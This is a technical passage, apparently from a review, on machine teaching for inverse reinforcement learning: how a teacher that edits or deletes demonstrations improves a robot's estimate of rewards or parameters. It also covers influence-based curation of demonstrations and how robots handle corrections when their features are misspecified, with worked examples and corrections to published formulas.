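Suppose the owner's route goes in front of the laptop on 45% of trips, behind it on 35% and over it on 20%. The robot has ten recordings, of which 7 go in front, 2 behind and 1 over. The table shows the lowest error the teacher can achieve. The error is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the recorded shares and the true ones.

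| Edits | Best counts | L1 error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 2, 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 6, 3, 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 5, 3, 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 or more | 5, 3, 2 | 0.1 |

Each of the first two edits moves one of the ten trips from a route with too many to one with too few, which reduces the error by 0.2. Further edits don't reduce the error because ten trips can't be split into 4.5, 3.5 and 2.

Lourenço and colleagues put this into a formula. If p̂ stands for the original frequencies, the error after b edits is

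max(‖p₀ − p̂‖₁ − 2b/N, e_min), with e_min = ‖p₀ − [Np₀]/N‖₁

The square brackets mean rounding to whole numbers that still add up to N. The smallest budget that reaches e_min is N/2 times the difference between the original error and e_min, rounded up. In the example, this is 5 × 0.4 = 2. (The paper's own example has 17 observations with starting shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which 17 observations cannot produce exactly.)

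The formula is exact for two categories, but with three or more it gives only a lower limit on the error. Suppose the true shares of three routes are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, and the ten trips have counts of 3, 3 and 4. The original error is 0.36, so the formula gives 0.16 after one edit. The best counts the teacher can reach are 2, 3 and 5, with an error of 0.18, because the first route's share was only 0.09 too high and removing one trip lowers it by 0.10.

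The rounding error, e_min, depends on the amount of data, not on the budget. With K categories it is at most K/(2N). In the three-route example it disappears with 20 trips, which can split into 9, 7 and 4. A teacher who may delete trips can sometimes avoid it too. If the true share is 75%, no edit to ten trips can match it, but deleting two can if six of the remaining eight go around the laptop.

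The number of recordings also limits how accurately the robot can infer the reward. In the two-route task, an owner with a weight of 1 goes around the laptop on 73.1% of trips. With ten recordings, the closest share the teacher can produce is 70%, which gives a weight of 0.85, so the weight is still off by 0.15 even with an unlimited budget. With 100 recordings, the teacher can reach 73%, which gives a weight of 0.995.

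### A fixed budget matters less as the data grow

With a small budget, most of the remaining error usually comes from chance. For two categories, Lourenço and colleagues worked out the exact effect of a budget of b edits when the expected count is a whole number. If the recorded count is within b of the expected count, the teacher makes them equal; otherwise, the teacher moves it b closer. In simulations with a true probability of 0.4, two edits reduced the variance of the learner's estimate by up to a factor of ten.

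A single edit helps less when there are more recordings. For the owner who goes around the laptop on 80% of trips, one edit to a set of ten recordings reduces the variance of the estimated share by 77%, because it changes a count of seven or nine trips around the laptop to eight. With 1,000 recordings, one edit reduces the variance by only about 12%.

Lourenço, Winqvist and colleagues (2021), in *A Teacher-Student Markov Decision Process-based Framework for Online Correctional Learning*, derived a bound for observations that can be any whole number from 0 to M. Let S be the sum of the N observations, Nμ its expected value and S̃ the sum after the edits. The budget B is now the total amount by which the teacher may change the sum. If Nμ is a whole number, the edited sum can miss it by t or more only if the original sum missed it by at least t + B. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often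 a sum of independent bounded quantities strays far from its mean, then gives

P(|S̃ − Nμ| ≥ t) = P(|S − Nμ| ≥ t + B) ≤ 2 exp(−2(t + B)² / (NM²))

for every t above zero. The mean squared error is the integral of 2t times this probability. Writing u for t + B,

E[(S̃ − Nμ)²] ≤ 4 ∫ (u − B) exp(−2u² / (NM²)) du ≤ NM² exp(−2B² / (NM²))

where u runs from B to infinity and the last step drops the −B. The learner's estimate is the average S̃/N, so dividing by N² gives

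var(S̃/N) ≤ (M²/N) exp(−2B² / (NM²))

because a variance is never larger than the mean squared error around another point. (The paper leaves out the 1/N, which makes its bound true but N times weaker. It also doesn't state that Nμ must be a whole number. When it isn't, some rounding error remains and the argument fails.)

To see what share of the original variance is left, suppose that all values from 0 to M are equally likely. Each observation then has a variance of M(M + 2)/12, and

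var(S̃/N) / var(S/N) ≤ 12M/(M + 2) · exp(−2B² / (NM²))

The published version has 6M/(5M + 1) where it should have 12M/(M + 2), because its calculation of the variance uses M² instead of M²/4. For a fair coin, with M = 1, that calculation gives a variance of 1, but the true value is 1/4. Winqvist's thesis *Learning in the Loop* (2023), which retells this work, repeats the error.

The correction makes the guarantee much weaker. For coin flips, the factor in front is 4 instead of 1, and for large M it approaches 12 instead of 1.2. A bound above 1 guarantees nothing, so for 100 coin flips the teacher needs a budget of at least 9 before the corrected bound guarantees any improvement. The corrected bound is also very loose. With a budget of 10, it guarantees that at most 54% of the variance is left, but only about 1% actually is.

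The bound still correctly describes how the budget must grow with the data. B and N appear in the exponent only as B²/N, so keeping the same guarantee with four times as much data requires twice the budget. This is because the sampling error of an average shrinks like 1/√N, while a budget of B can move the average by at most B/N. For the owner who goes around the laptop 80% of the time, the count typically misses its expected value by about 1.3 trips out of 10, 13 out of 1,000 and 126 out of 100,000. A teacher who wants to remove most of this error must make more edits as the data grow, but those edits are a shrinking share of the record.

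A teacher who selects observations and can discard any number of them benefits from more data because there are more to choose from, whereas a teacher with a fixed number of edits has more to correct. In *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset*, Ma, Nowak and colleagues (2018) studied a learner who estimates the centre of a bell curve by averaging. The average of all n observations has an error of order 1/√n, but the single observation closest to the centre has an error of only about 1/n, and the best set of k observations has an error of about 1/nᵏ. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 observations is typically off by 0.08 and the closest one by about 0.0125. With 10,000 observations, the figures are 0.008 and 0.000125.

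### Editing observations as they arrive

Often a teacher cannot wait for all the data. In the online version, observations arrive one at a time, and the teacher has to keep or change each one before seeing the next. Lourenço and colleagues treat this as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence under uncertainty. It has four parts:

- The state consists of the count for each category so far, the number of edits left, and the observation that has just arrived.
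- The possible actions are to keep that observation or change it to another category.
- The next observation then arrives at random, with probabilities that the teacher knows.
- The reward is zero until the end, and then it is minus the L1 error of the learner's estimate.

In Winqvist's example, the counts for A, B and C are 4, 5 and 6, the teacher has four edits left, and the latest observation is an A. If the teacher changes it to a B, the counts become 3, 6 and 6, and three edits remain. The next observation then adds one to the count for its category.

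The teacher can find the best policy by dynamic programming, which solves the last decision first and works backwards. This is easy for small problems, but the number of states grows quickly. With up to 100 observations, three categories give about 177,000 possible sets of counts, and ten give about 47 trillion.

Lourenço and colleagues tested the policy in 50 runs. Each run had five observations, a budget of one edit, and three categories (0, 1 and 2) with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The teacher reduced the error considerably, to a level they describe as close to the batch solution. They plot the errors without giving averages, but the problem is small enough to calculate the expected L1 error exactly. It is 0.51 without a teacher, 0.33 with the best online policy and 0.26 with the best batch edit.

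In run 11, the teacher made the estimate worse. The first four observations were 1, 2, 0 and 2, and the teacher changed the fourth to 0. The table shows why the estimate got worse.

| Fifth observation | Probability | Error if the teacher keeps the 2 | Error if the teacher changes it to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Expected error | | 0.38 | 0.28 |

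The edit was the right decision, but it had a 40% chance of doing harm. The fifth observation was a 0, and the error doubled from 0.2 to 0.4. Lourenço and colleagues attribute this to an unlikely observation, although 0 was the most likely of the three possible values.

The teacher took this risk because the fourth observation was its last chance to use the budget. The process ends as soon as the fifth arrives, so the teacher can never edit that one. If the teacher could have waited and edited the fifth, the error would have been 0.2 whatever that observation was. Allowing this in every run would lower the expected error from 0.33 to 0.27, nearly as good as the batch solution. Most of the online teacher's extra error in this experiment therefore comes from being unable to edit the last observation, and little comes from not knowing the future.

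The teacher's decision is simpler with only two categories. Once one outcome has occurred more often than it should in the whole sequence, later observations cannot remove the surplus, and there is only one category to change it to. The best policy is to wait for a surplus and then edit. In 50 runs with ten observations and equal probabilities, this policy always matched the batch solution. A perfect match should be impossible if the teacher cannot edit the last observation, because in about a quarter of all sequences the surplus appears only with the tenth. The two experiments therefore seem to have used different rules.

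### Estimating a parameter from an animal's actions

The last experiment in the 2021 paper is closer to IRL, because the learner infers a hidden property of an agent from what the agent does. The agent is a simulated animal, which Lourenço, Mattila and colleagues modelled on an experiment with mice in *A Biologically-Inspired Computational Model of Time Perception* (2023). It presses a start button, hears two tones, and presses "short" or "long" to classify the interval between them. It judges the interval from fading memory traces, called microstimuli, that each tone leaves. With too few traces, it cannot tell intervals apart.

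The learner estimates the number of traces by running the simulation with each possible number and choosing the one that makes the animal's observed actions most probable. Given enough data, this works without a teacher. With four traces and 2,000 rounds of the task, the estimate was correct in all 30 tests. It took about 1,000 rounds to become this reliable, because the animal acts partly at random while learning the task. Leaving out most of the random actions reduced this to about 800.

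A teacher helps more when the learner sees only a few actions. In Lourenço and colleagues' example, the learner saw ten actions and concluded that the animal had one trace. After the teacher changed two of the ten, the learner correctly concluded that the animal had four. Over 1,000 repetitions, larger budgets led to fewer wrong estimates.

Rounding matters less here than in the coffee task because the learner chooses among a few whole numbers. The edited actions only have to fit four traces better than any other number of traces, even if they don't match the true probabilities exactly.

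However, this example makes a weak case for editing data instead of sending parameters. The teacher already knows the answer is four, the learner uses the same model, and a single digit is neither abstract nor hard to transmit. The edits also give the learner a false record of what the animal did. This is harmless if the learner only wants the number of traces, but two of the ten actions never happened, which could mislead anyone who reused the data to study something else about the animal.

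## 2023: edited demonstrations change a robot's reward function

The integer program from 2020 suits a learner that only counts how often each of a few outcomes occurs. A robot that infers a reward works with feature counts, which can take any value, and turns them into weights by a less direct rule. In 2023, Winqvist and colleagues reformulated the teacher's problem to cover such learners and applied the new version to the coffee robot, but the numbers they published for that example do not follow from the rule they gave.

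### Edits as a transport plan

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving a quantity from one place to another at the lowest cost. In the classic version, a builder has piles of sand in some places, needs set amounts in others, and pays to move each load according to the distance. Lourenço and colleagues had already noted that choosing edits resembles this problem. Each of N recordings holds a share of 1/N, and changing a recording from one value to another moves that share from the first value to the second.

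Winqvist and colleagues made the connection exact, with one difference from the sand. The starting shares must match the recordings, but the teacher is free to choose where the shares end up. The teacher looks for a plan p(y, ỹ), which gives the share to move from value y to value ỹ, that will

minimise ‖θ₀ − J(p̃)‖² subject to average cost ≤ b/N

Here θ₀ is the true parameter, p̃ is the distribution after the move, and b is the budget. J is the learner's rule for turning a distribution into an estimate.

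Take again the owner who goes in front of the laptop on 45% of trips, behind it on 35% and over it on 20%. The ten recordings contain 7, 2 and 1 of these, and the teacher may make two edits. If the learner simply reads off the shares, the best plan is this:

| Recorded route | Share that ends in front | Share that ends behind | Share that ends over |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front (0.7) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
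| Behind (0.2) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Over (0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The plan moves a total share of 0.2, the most that two edits in ten allow. The teacher cannot change one and a quarter trips, so it must convert the plan into whole edits. Winqvist and colleagues do this at random. Each trip in front of the laptop stays as it is with probability 0.5/0.7, or 71%, becomes a trip behind it with probability 18%, and becomes a trip over it with probability 11%. The teacher draws many altered data sets this way, discards those with too many edits, computes the learner's estimate from each of the rest, and keeps the data set that gives the smallest error. If none improves on the original, the teacher leaves the data unchanged.

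In the example, about 68% of the draws stay within two edits, and about 15% produce the best possible counts of 5, 3 and 2. A teacher who draws 1,000 data sets is practically certain to find those counts.

Most learners compute something more complicated than shares. An estimate of a variance, for example, depends on the square of the mean, so the effect of one edit depends on the others. Winqvist and colleagues therefore replace J with a linear approximation around the recorded data, which makes the plan easy to compute. Suppose ten observations have a mean of 0 and the teacher changes one of them from 2 to −1. The approximation predicts that the variance will fall by 0.3, but it falls by 0.39 because the edit also shifts the mean. The teacher recomputes the estimate for every candidate, so this error does not affect the final choice among them, but a poor approximation can generate poor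 candidates.

Winqvist suggests other ways to use a plan. The teacher could make one change, recompute the plan and repeat, which would keep the approximation up to date. The teacher could also always make the change with the highest probability.

In the simplest version, the teacher may change an observation only into a value that already occurs in the data. This version therefore shares a limit with selection, because if all the recordings go over the laptop, the teacher has no other route to change them into. Winqvist describes an alternative that draws the new values from a separate distribution, but it requires interpolation and an estimate of the data's density. The plan also has an entry for every pair of values, so it has 2,500 entries for 50 distinct observations and a million for 1,000.

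### Tests on two standard distributions

In the first test, the learner estimated the variance of a bell curve whose true variance is 1. The learner saw 10, 20 or 50 observations, and the teacher could change 0, 1, 5 or 10 of them, choosing from 1,000 candidate data sets each time. Over 100 repetitions, the average error fell as the number of observations grew, and fell further as the teacher was allowed to change more of them.

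The teacher was bound to improve the estimate somewhat, because it compares every candidate with the true value and rejects any that makes the estimate worse. Winqvist and colleagues compared the budgets with one another and with no teacher, but not with a simpler way of choosing edits. A computer could try all 90 possible changes without a plan when there are ten observations and one edit, but 50 observations and five edits allow hundreds of trillions of changes, so a plan could save a lot of searching.

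The second test used the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to model when appliances fail. The learner estimated its scale, whose true value was 2. This time an edit cost ten times the distance between the old and new values, with the distance first rounded up to a whole number. Winqvist and colleagues call this cost proportional, but the values had a standard deviation of only about 0.28 and nearly all lay less than 1 apart, so nearly every edit cost 10 regardless of its size.

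Budgets of 1 and 5 should then have allowed no edits. The procedure can make some anyway, because the plan stays within the budget only on average and the final check counts the edits instead of adding up how much of the budget each one uses. The error again fell with larger samples and budgets, but the test gives little evidence about a teacher for whom larger changes use more of the budget.

### Five trajectories, three features

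For the coffee robot, Winqvist and colleagues start from five demonstrations and the counts of three features. The teacher may change one count per feature. The learner starts with a weight of 0.5 for each feature and updates it by a version of the rule for learning from a push:

θ̃ᵢ = θ̂ᵢ + β(sum of recorded counts − sum of edited counts), with β = −0.001

Because β is negative, a feature whose total goes up gets a larger weight. These are the edits and the weights in Winqvist's thesis:

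| Feature | Recorded counts | Edit | True weight | Old estimate | Published new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 75, 50, 20, 5 | 5 becomes 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 90, 200, 10, 2, 30 | 90 becomes 30 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 50, 20, 3, 5, 10 | 50 becomes 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The new estimates are impressively close to the true weights. The distance between the weight vectors falls from 0.71 to 0.11.

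But the rule does not produce these numbers. The first edit raises the total by 45, so it should raise the weight by 0.045, not lower it by 0.45. The next table applies the rule as stated.

| Feature | Shift from the published edit | Resulting weight | Shift needed | Largest shift from any one swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.045 | 0.545 | −0.4 | 0.095 |
| 2 | −0.060 | 0.440 | +0.5 | 0.198 |
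| 3 | −0.030 | 0.470 | +0.3 | 0.047 |

All three weights move the wrong way, and the distance grows from 0.71 to 0.79. Better edits would not have helped much, because a total can change by at most the gap between the largest and smallest recorded counts, which is 95 for the first feature. Even if the teacher makes the best swap for every feature, a distance of 0.50 remains.

The published estimates match a step of β = +0.01, which is ten times as large and has the opposite sign. With that step, the published edits are also the best of the 20 possible swaps for each feature, so the table was very probably calculated with this value. The remaining errors of 0.05 and 0.1 are then a kind of rounding error, since no pair of recorded counts differs by exactly the right amount.

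A positive β lowers the robot's weight for a feature when the edited demonstrations contain more of that feature. This contradicts the example's explanation, in which paths further from the laptop increase the weight for distance. Setting β = −0.01 and reversing each swap, so that 50 becomes 5, 30 becomes 90 and 20 becomes 50, fixes the contradiction and still gives new weights of 0.05, 1.1 and 0.8.

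### From edited counts to a moving arm

Even with the repair, the example is a calculation on fifteen numbers, three counts for each of five demonstrations. The edits change the first demonstration's counts from 100, 90 and 50 to 100, 30 and 20, and the fifth's from 5, 30 and 10 to 50, 30 and 10. Winqvist and colleagues chose each edit separately and did not check whether the arm could follow a path with either set of counts. Redrawing a path usually changes several counts together, as pushing the arm does.

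They did not test the robot's behaviour with the new weights either. A rough check is to let the robot choose among the five recorded trajectories. The second is the best under the true weights, with a reward of 223.5. Both the old and new estimates rank it first, so the robot would lose no reward with either, despite the large change in the weights.

The edits can change the robot's choice if only the third and fifth trajectories are available. Their true rewards are 17.4 and 38.5, but with the old weights the robot values them at 31.5 and 22.5. It therefore picks the third, which has 21.1 less true reward than the fifth. With the published new weights it picks the fifth, but with the weights that the stated rule produces it still picks the third.

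The learner is also unusual because its rule subtracts the edited totals from the recorded ones. The robot therefore needs both versions of the data, whereas the general method gives it only the edited version. The rule also uses totals rather than averages, so one swap has the same effect among five demonstrations as among five thousand.

### How much a maximum-likelihood learner moves

The maximum-entropy learner instead matches E[Φ] to the demonstrated averages Φ̄, so if a teacher changes Φ̄ a little, the weights have to change until E[Φ] matches Φ̄ again.

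How fast the expected counts respond to the weights follows from the noisily rational model. Raising θⱼ changes the probability of a trajectory at the rate P(ξ)(Φⱼ(ξ) − E[Φⱼ]). Multiplying by Φᵢ(ξ) and adding up over all trajectories gives

∂E[Φᵢ]/∂θⱼ = E[ΦᵢΦⱼ] − E[Φᵢ]E[Φⱼ]

This is the covariance of the two features, which measures how far they vary together. If C is the matrix of all these covariances, a small change Δθ in the weights changes the expected counts by about CΔθ. That has to equal the change in the averages, so

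Δθ ≈ C⁻¹ΔΦ̄

With one feature, C is that feature's variance. In the toy task with two routes, suppose six of ten trips go around the laptop. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Changing one more trip to go around the laptop raises the average by 0.1, so the rule predicts that the weight will rise by 0.1/0.24, or 0.417. The exact rise is 0.442. The rule becomes less accurate as the demonstrations become more uniform. For a change from eight trips around the laptop to nine, it predicts a rise of 0.625, but the exact rise is 0.811. For a change from nine to ten, it predicts 1.11, but no finite weight fits when all ten trips take that route.

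With several features, an edit to one of them generally changes the weights of the others. Suppose that distance from the laptop and lowness over the table both have a variance of 1 and, on this table, a correlation of 0.8, because most routes that avoid the laptop also run low. If the teacher raises the average distance by 0.1 and leaves lowness unchanged, the weight for distance rises by about 0.28 and the weight for lowness falls by about 0.22. Someone who wanted more distance would normally have ended up lower as well. Since lowness did not increase, the learner infers that the owner cares less about it. A teacher who picks the edits one feature at a time, as in the example with five trajectories, would miss this effect.

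If two features always rise and fall together, C has no inverse, and the demonstrations cannot show which of the two the owner cares about.

The true weights in Winqvist and colleagues' example also fit the demonstrations very poorly under this learner's model. With weights of 0.1, 1 and 0.8, the second trajectory is worth 83.5 more than the next best, so the owner would choose it about 10³⁶ times as often and would practically never produce the other four demonstrations. For a maximum-likelihood learner to infer those weights from these trajectories, the teacher would have to replace almost every demonstration with a copy of the second one.

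The small-edit rule assumes that people are noisy. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) instead states the matching condition for a policy that optimises the learned reward. If the learner models behaviour as perfect, the best trajectory stays the same as the weights change, until another trajectory earns a higher reward and the expected counts jump, so a small edit has no proportionate effect on the weights.

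### Changing a demonstration or deleting it

A teacher who can alter a demonstration can usually also leave it out, but the two interventions give different estimates. Suppose the owner's true weight for going around the laptop is 1, so they go around it on 73.1% of trips, but they did so on only six of the ten recorded trips.

| Intervention | Trips around the laptop | Estimated weight | Error in the weight |
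|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 | 0.405 | 0.595 |
| Change one trip | 7 of 10 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Change two trips | 8 of 10 | 1.386 | 0.386 |
| Delete one trip over the laptop | 6 of 9 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| Delete two trips over the laptop | 6 of 8 | 1.099 | 0.099 |

A teacher who can correct only one demonstration should edit it, but one who can correct two should delete them. Deletion is better in the second case only because 6/8 happens to be closer to 73.1% than 7/10 is.

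If 60 of 100 trips went around the laptop, rounding would hardly matter, and the teacher could get within 0.01 of the true weight by changing 13 trips or deleting 18. It takes more deletions because an edit replaces a trip over the laptop with one around it, while a deletion only removes the trip over it. In general, the number of deletions needed is the number of edits divided by the true share of trips around the laptop.

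After deletion, every remaining demonstration is one that really happened, so the teacher never has to check whether the arm could follow an edited path. But the learner has less data, and if it tracks its own uncertainty, it will be more uncertain. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.69 after one edit and 0.82 after two deletions. Both are far larger than the actual errors, because the formula assumes that nobody chose the data.

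### Influence functions for robots that copy

The small-edit rule is a special case of a tool from statistics called an influence function, which estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, give the general form. The effect of an example z on any measure of performance f is

−∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

where ∇f is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise f fastest, ℓ(z) is the model's loss on the example, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For the maximum-entropy learner, H is exactly the covariance matrix C.

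Since 2025, several groups have used influence functions to decide which demonstrations a robot should learn from. Their robots learn by behaviour cloning rather than by inferring rewards. In behaviour cloning, a neural network learns to output the action that the demonstrator took in each situation. The researchers delete or select demonstrations but do not edit them.

Agia and colleagues first train a robot on all the demonstrations and let it attempt the task, 100 times in simulation or 25 times in reality. Each attempt scores +1 for success or −1 for failure. They then estimate how much each demonstration contributed to the actions in each attempt, add the contributions to successes, subtract the contributions to failures, and drop the demonstrations with the lowest totals. This removes the strongest assumption in correctional learning, that the teacher knows the right parameters, because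 the teacher only has to recognise success.

In one test, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and one third picked it up. The researchers changed how the weight was distributed in the bin, so that sliding no longer worked. The robot trained on all the demonstrations slid the bin every time and failed. After curation it succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts, even though the only attempts available to the method were failures. In another test, the robot had learned to associate a white background with pulling a book out horizontally, and it pulled that way even when a second book lay on top. Curation raised its success rate from 44% to 84%.

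The demonstrations that help a robot are not always the ones that people rate highly. In simulated tasks with quality labels, a rival method kept higher-rated demonstrations, but robots trained on Agia and colleagues' selection did as well or better. The benefit also depended on the task, since about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance in one, while removing almost any demonstration hurt performance in another. The method scores each demonstration separately, so it ignores interactions between them, such as when two demonstrations are each useful only if the other is missing.

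In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) use a small set of good demonstrations instead of scored attempts. They measure how much each recorded action would help the robot predict the actions in that set. Adding up the effect over the whole set was noisy, because an example of picking something up does little to help predict how to turn a screw, so they count only the best match. They then average these scores over each trajectory and keep or drop it whole. When they selected single actions instead, they got too many moments of grasping and too few of reaching.

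To save computation, Lee and colleagues also leave out H⁻¹. For a reward learner, this would mean ignoring the covariances, so the prediction would miss the 0.22 drop in the weight for lowness. The shortcut worked well enough for their purpose. In one simulated test, half of the 200 demonstrations were failures, and ten successful ones served as the reference set. Across their experiments, robots trained on the selected data had success rates up to 23.2% higher in simulation and up to 30.0% higher in the real world than robots trained on data chosen by similarity.

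Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATHENA*, keep an approximation of H⁻¹ and make it fast enough to compute for robot models with billions of parameters. Their shortcuts cut the computation for 50 tasks from 8,054.6 to 25.7 hours on a graphics processor. They rank each demonstration by multiplying two scores, one for its effect on its own task and one for its effect on the other tasks, so that tasks with strong signals do not dominate the ranking.

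In simulation, a robot trained on half of the 2,500 demonstrations succeeded in 43.4% of attempts under familiar conditions, the same rate as a robot trained on all of them. Under randomised conditions, it succeeded in 17.3% of attempts, compared with 15.4% for the full set. On six tasks with a real robot, training on two thirds of the data gave a success rate of 68%, compared with 60% for the full set. With 25 attempts per task, that is 102 successes against 90, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in seven if the two robots were equally good. The comparison with other ways of discarding a third of the data is more convincing, because random deletion gave 50% and keeping the demonstrations with the best quality scores gave 47.3%.

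*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) studies a reward model learned from human preferences, not robot demonstrations. It measures how each human judgement changes the model's error on a small validation set. If experts supply that set, the people giving feedback can see which of their judgements agree with the experts' and adjust.

The same calculation would work for IRL. Suppose six of the ten recorded trips go around the laptop, but eight of ten do in a set the owner has approved. The influence of a recorded trip on how well the learner predicts the approved set is (0.8 − 0.6)(φ − 0.6)/0.24, where φ is 1 for a trip around the laptop and 0 for a trip over it. Each trip over the laptop scores −0.5 and each trip around it scores +0.33, so the teacher should delete some of the trips over it. But a robot with only a few reward weights could learn them directly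 from the ten approved trips, while a neural network with billions of parameters could not learn from so few examples.

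## 2018 to 2026: corrections that the robot's features cannot express

All the methods so far adjust the weights on a list of features and assume that the list is complete. Suppose nobody gave the coffee robot a feature for distance from the laptop. The owner pushes the arm 20 centimetres away from the laptop and accidentally lifts it a little. In the earlier version of this example, the robot raised its laptop weight by 0.8 and lowered its weight for staying low by 0.24. Without the laptop feature, the robot makes only the second change, which comes from the accidental lift. It infers that the owner wants the cup carried higher, and on the next trip it passes over the laptop again, higher up. Updating one feature at a time does not help, because staying low is the only feature whose count changed.

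*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem with a person who pushes the arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also brings the cup nearer the table, so the robot learns to stay near the table. Tracking uncertainty doesn't prevent this, because the robot only weighs its possible rewards against one another and doesn't allow for all of them being wrong. In Losey and O'Malley's Kalman filter, the formula that shrinks the uncertainty does not contain the push, so the robot becomes more certain however badly the push fits its features.

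Demonstrations can mislead a robot in the same way. Suppose the owner's reward gives a weight of 1 to distance from the laptop and 0 to lowness. Among the possible trajectories, both feature counts follow bell curves with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Because of that correlation, the owner's preference for distance raises the average lowness by 0.8, and a maximum-entropy learner without the distance feature infers a weight of 0.8 for lowness. More demonstrations make that estimate more precise but do not move it toward the correct value of 0.

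### What a missing feature can cost

A teacher who knows which features the learner lacks can work out how much reward is at stake. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, call their measure of this "teaching risk". They describe the learner's view with a matrix A. If the true feature counts are Φ, the learner sees only AΦ, so it cannot see any difference v between two trajectories for which Av = 0. With the true weights θ scaled to length 1, the teaching risk is

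ρ = max θ · v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

Teaching risk is the most reward that a change of size 1 can gain or lose when the robot cannot see the change. Suppose the owner's weights are 0.8 for distance from the laptop and 0.6 for lowness, and the robot sees only lowness. Its teaching risk is then 0.8. Two equally low routes with distance counts of 130 and 170 look identical to it. If the teacher demonstrates the route with 170 and the robot takes the one with 130, the robot loses 0.8 × 40 = 32 in reward.

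Haug and colleagues proved a general limit on the gap between the teacher's true reward and the learner's:

gap < ε/σ + ρD

Here ε is the gap between the learner's feature counts and the teacher's, as the learner sees them, σ is the smallest factor by which A scales any visible difference, and D is the greatest distance between the true feature counts of any two policies. Better imitation reduces the first term but not the second.

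The best behaviour may then be a bad demonstration. In one of their examples, five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. An optimal teacher ends up alternating between the two right-hand cells, for an average of 0.75 per step. To the learner, alternating between the two left-hand cells is an equally good imitation, but it averages −0.75. If the teacher alternates between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, the teacher's average falls to 0.25, but the worst imitation averages −0.25.

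Teaching the robot a feature, for example by installing a sensor, adds a row to A. A robot with no features has a teaching risk of 1. Teaching it distance from the laptop lowers the risk to 0.6, while teaching it lowness instead lowers the risk to 0.8. A sensor that reported only the sum of the two would lower it to 0.14, because the robot would miss only changes that raise one feature and lower the other by the same amount, which the owner hardly minds. A feature equal to the reward itself would bring the risk to zero, but teaching it would amount to giving the robot the answer. Haug and colleagues therefore let the teacher choose only from a fixed list of features. Their algorithm repeatedly teaches whichever one lowers the risk most.

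They tested it on 100 random grids with 100 true features each. For each grid, they drew a separate set of 70 random features that the teacher could teach. Learners did clearly better with features the algorithm chose than with features chosen at random. A rival algorithm simulated a round of learning for every feature not yet taught and picked the one that led to the best performance. It did slightly better, but it took far longer and required knowing how the learner learns. In a separate test, learners with a lower teaching risk performed more consistently, but many with a high risk also did well, so the bound is very loose.

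Haug and colleagues also proved that if the teaching risk is above zero, the best policy never looks best to the learner. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature counts has a smooth boundary. In a world with finitely many states and actions, that set has corners, and the result can fail. For example, if one route is both the lowest and the farthest from the laptop, a robot that can detect only how low a route is will still choose it.

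The teacher must know the true weights and the learner's view to calculate the teaching risk. An owner who pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop may not know that the robot has no laptop feature, so the robot has to detect that a feature is missing.

### Learning less from a push that does not fit

Bobu and colleagues' 2018 method checks whether a correction took more effort than necessary. An owner who wanted only to change the cup's height could do it most easily by pushing straight up or down. A mostly sideways push would waste effort, so the owner probably wanted something else.

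The robot bends its planned trajectory in the direction of the push, as before, and computes the new feature counts. It then searches for the smallest push u* that would have produced the same counts, and compares it with the actual push u:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The number β̂ is the robot's confidence that its features account for the push, k is the number of directions in which a push can act (seven for an arm with seven joints), and λ is the price of effort. (The 2018 version leaves out λ.)

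The formula comes from the noisily rational model with the reward and effort terms multiplied by β. All pushes that lead to the same feature counts earn the same reward, so only their effort differs. With Laplace's method, the log-probability of the actual push is

−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β + a constant

and setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives β̂.

Suppose the robot knows only about height, pushes act in two directions, and λ = 1. A push of 4 units sideways and 3 down has a squared size of 25. The smallest push with the same effect on height is 3 units straight down, with a squared size of 9. The difference is 16, so β̂ = 2/(2 × 16), or about 0.06. If the owner pushes 3 units down and only 0.5 sideways, β̂ is 4.

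The robot then converts β̂ into a probability p that the push was about a feature it knows, and scales the usual update by it:

θ̂_new = θ̂ + αp(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

If p = 1, this is the 2017 rule, and if p = 0, the robot learns nothing. With p = 0.1, the mistaken change of −0.24 in the lowness weight shrinks to −0.024. (The full formula for p also depends on the new weights, so the robot has to solve for both together.)

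To calibrate p, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from 12 people who each knew which feature they were correcting. They then removed features from the robot's list and recalculated the robot's confidence. Confidence was significantly higher for pushes that corrected features still on the list (p-value 0.0017).

Another 12 people corrected a real arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they had to correct. In those tasks, the confidence method left the arm's motion significantly closer to the desired feature counts than the 2017 rule (p = 0.001), and the weights shifted less. When the robot had the right feature, the two methods showed no significant difference. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the confidence method, but they did not find the robot better at completing or understanding the task.

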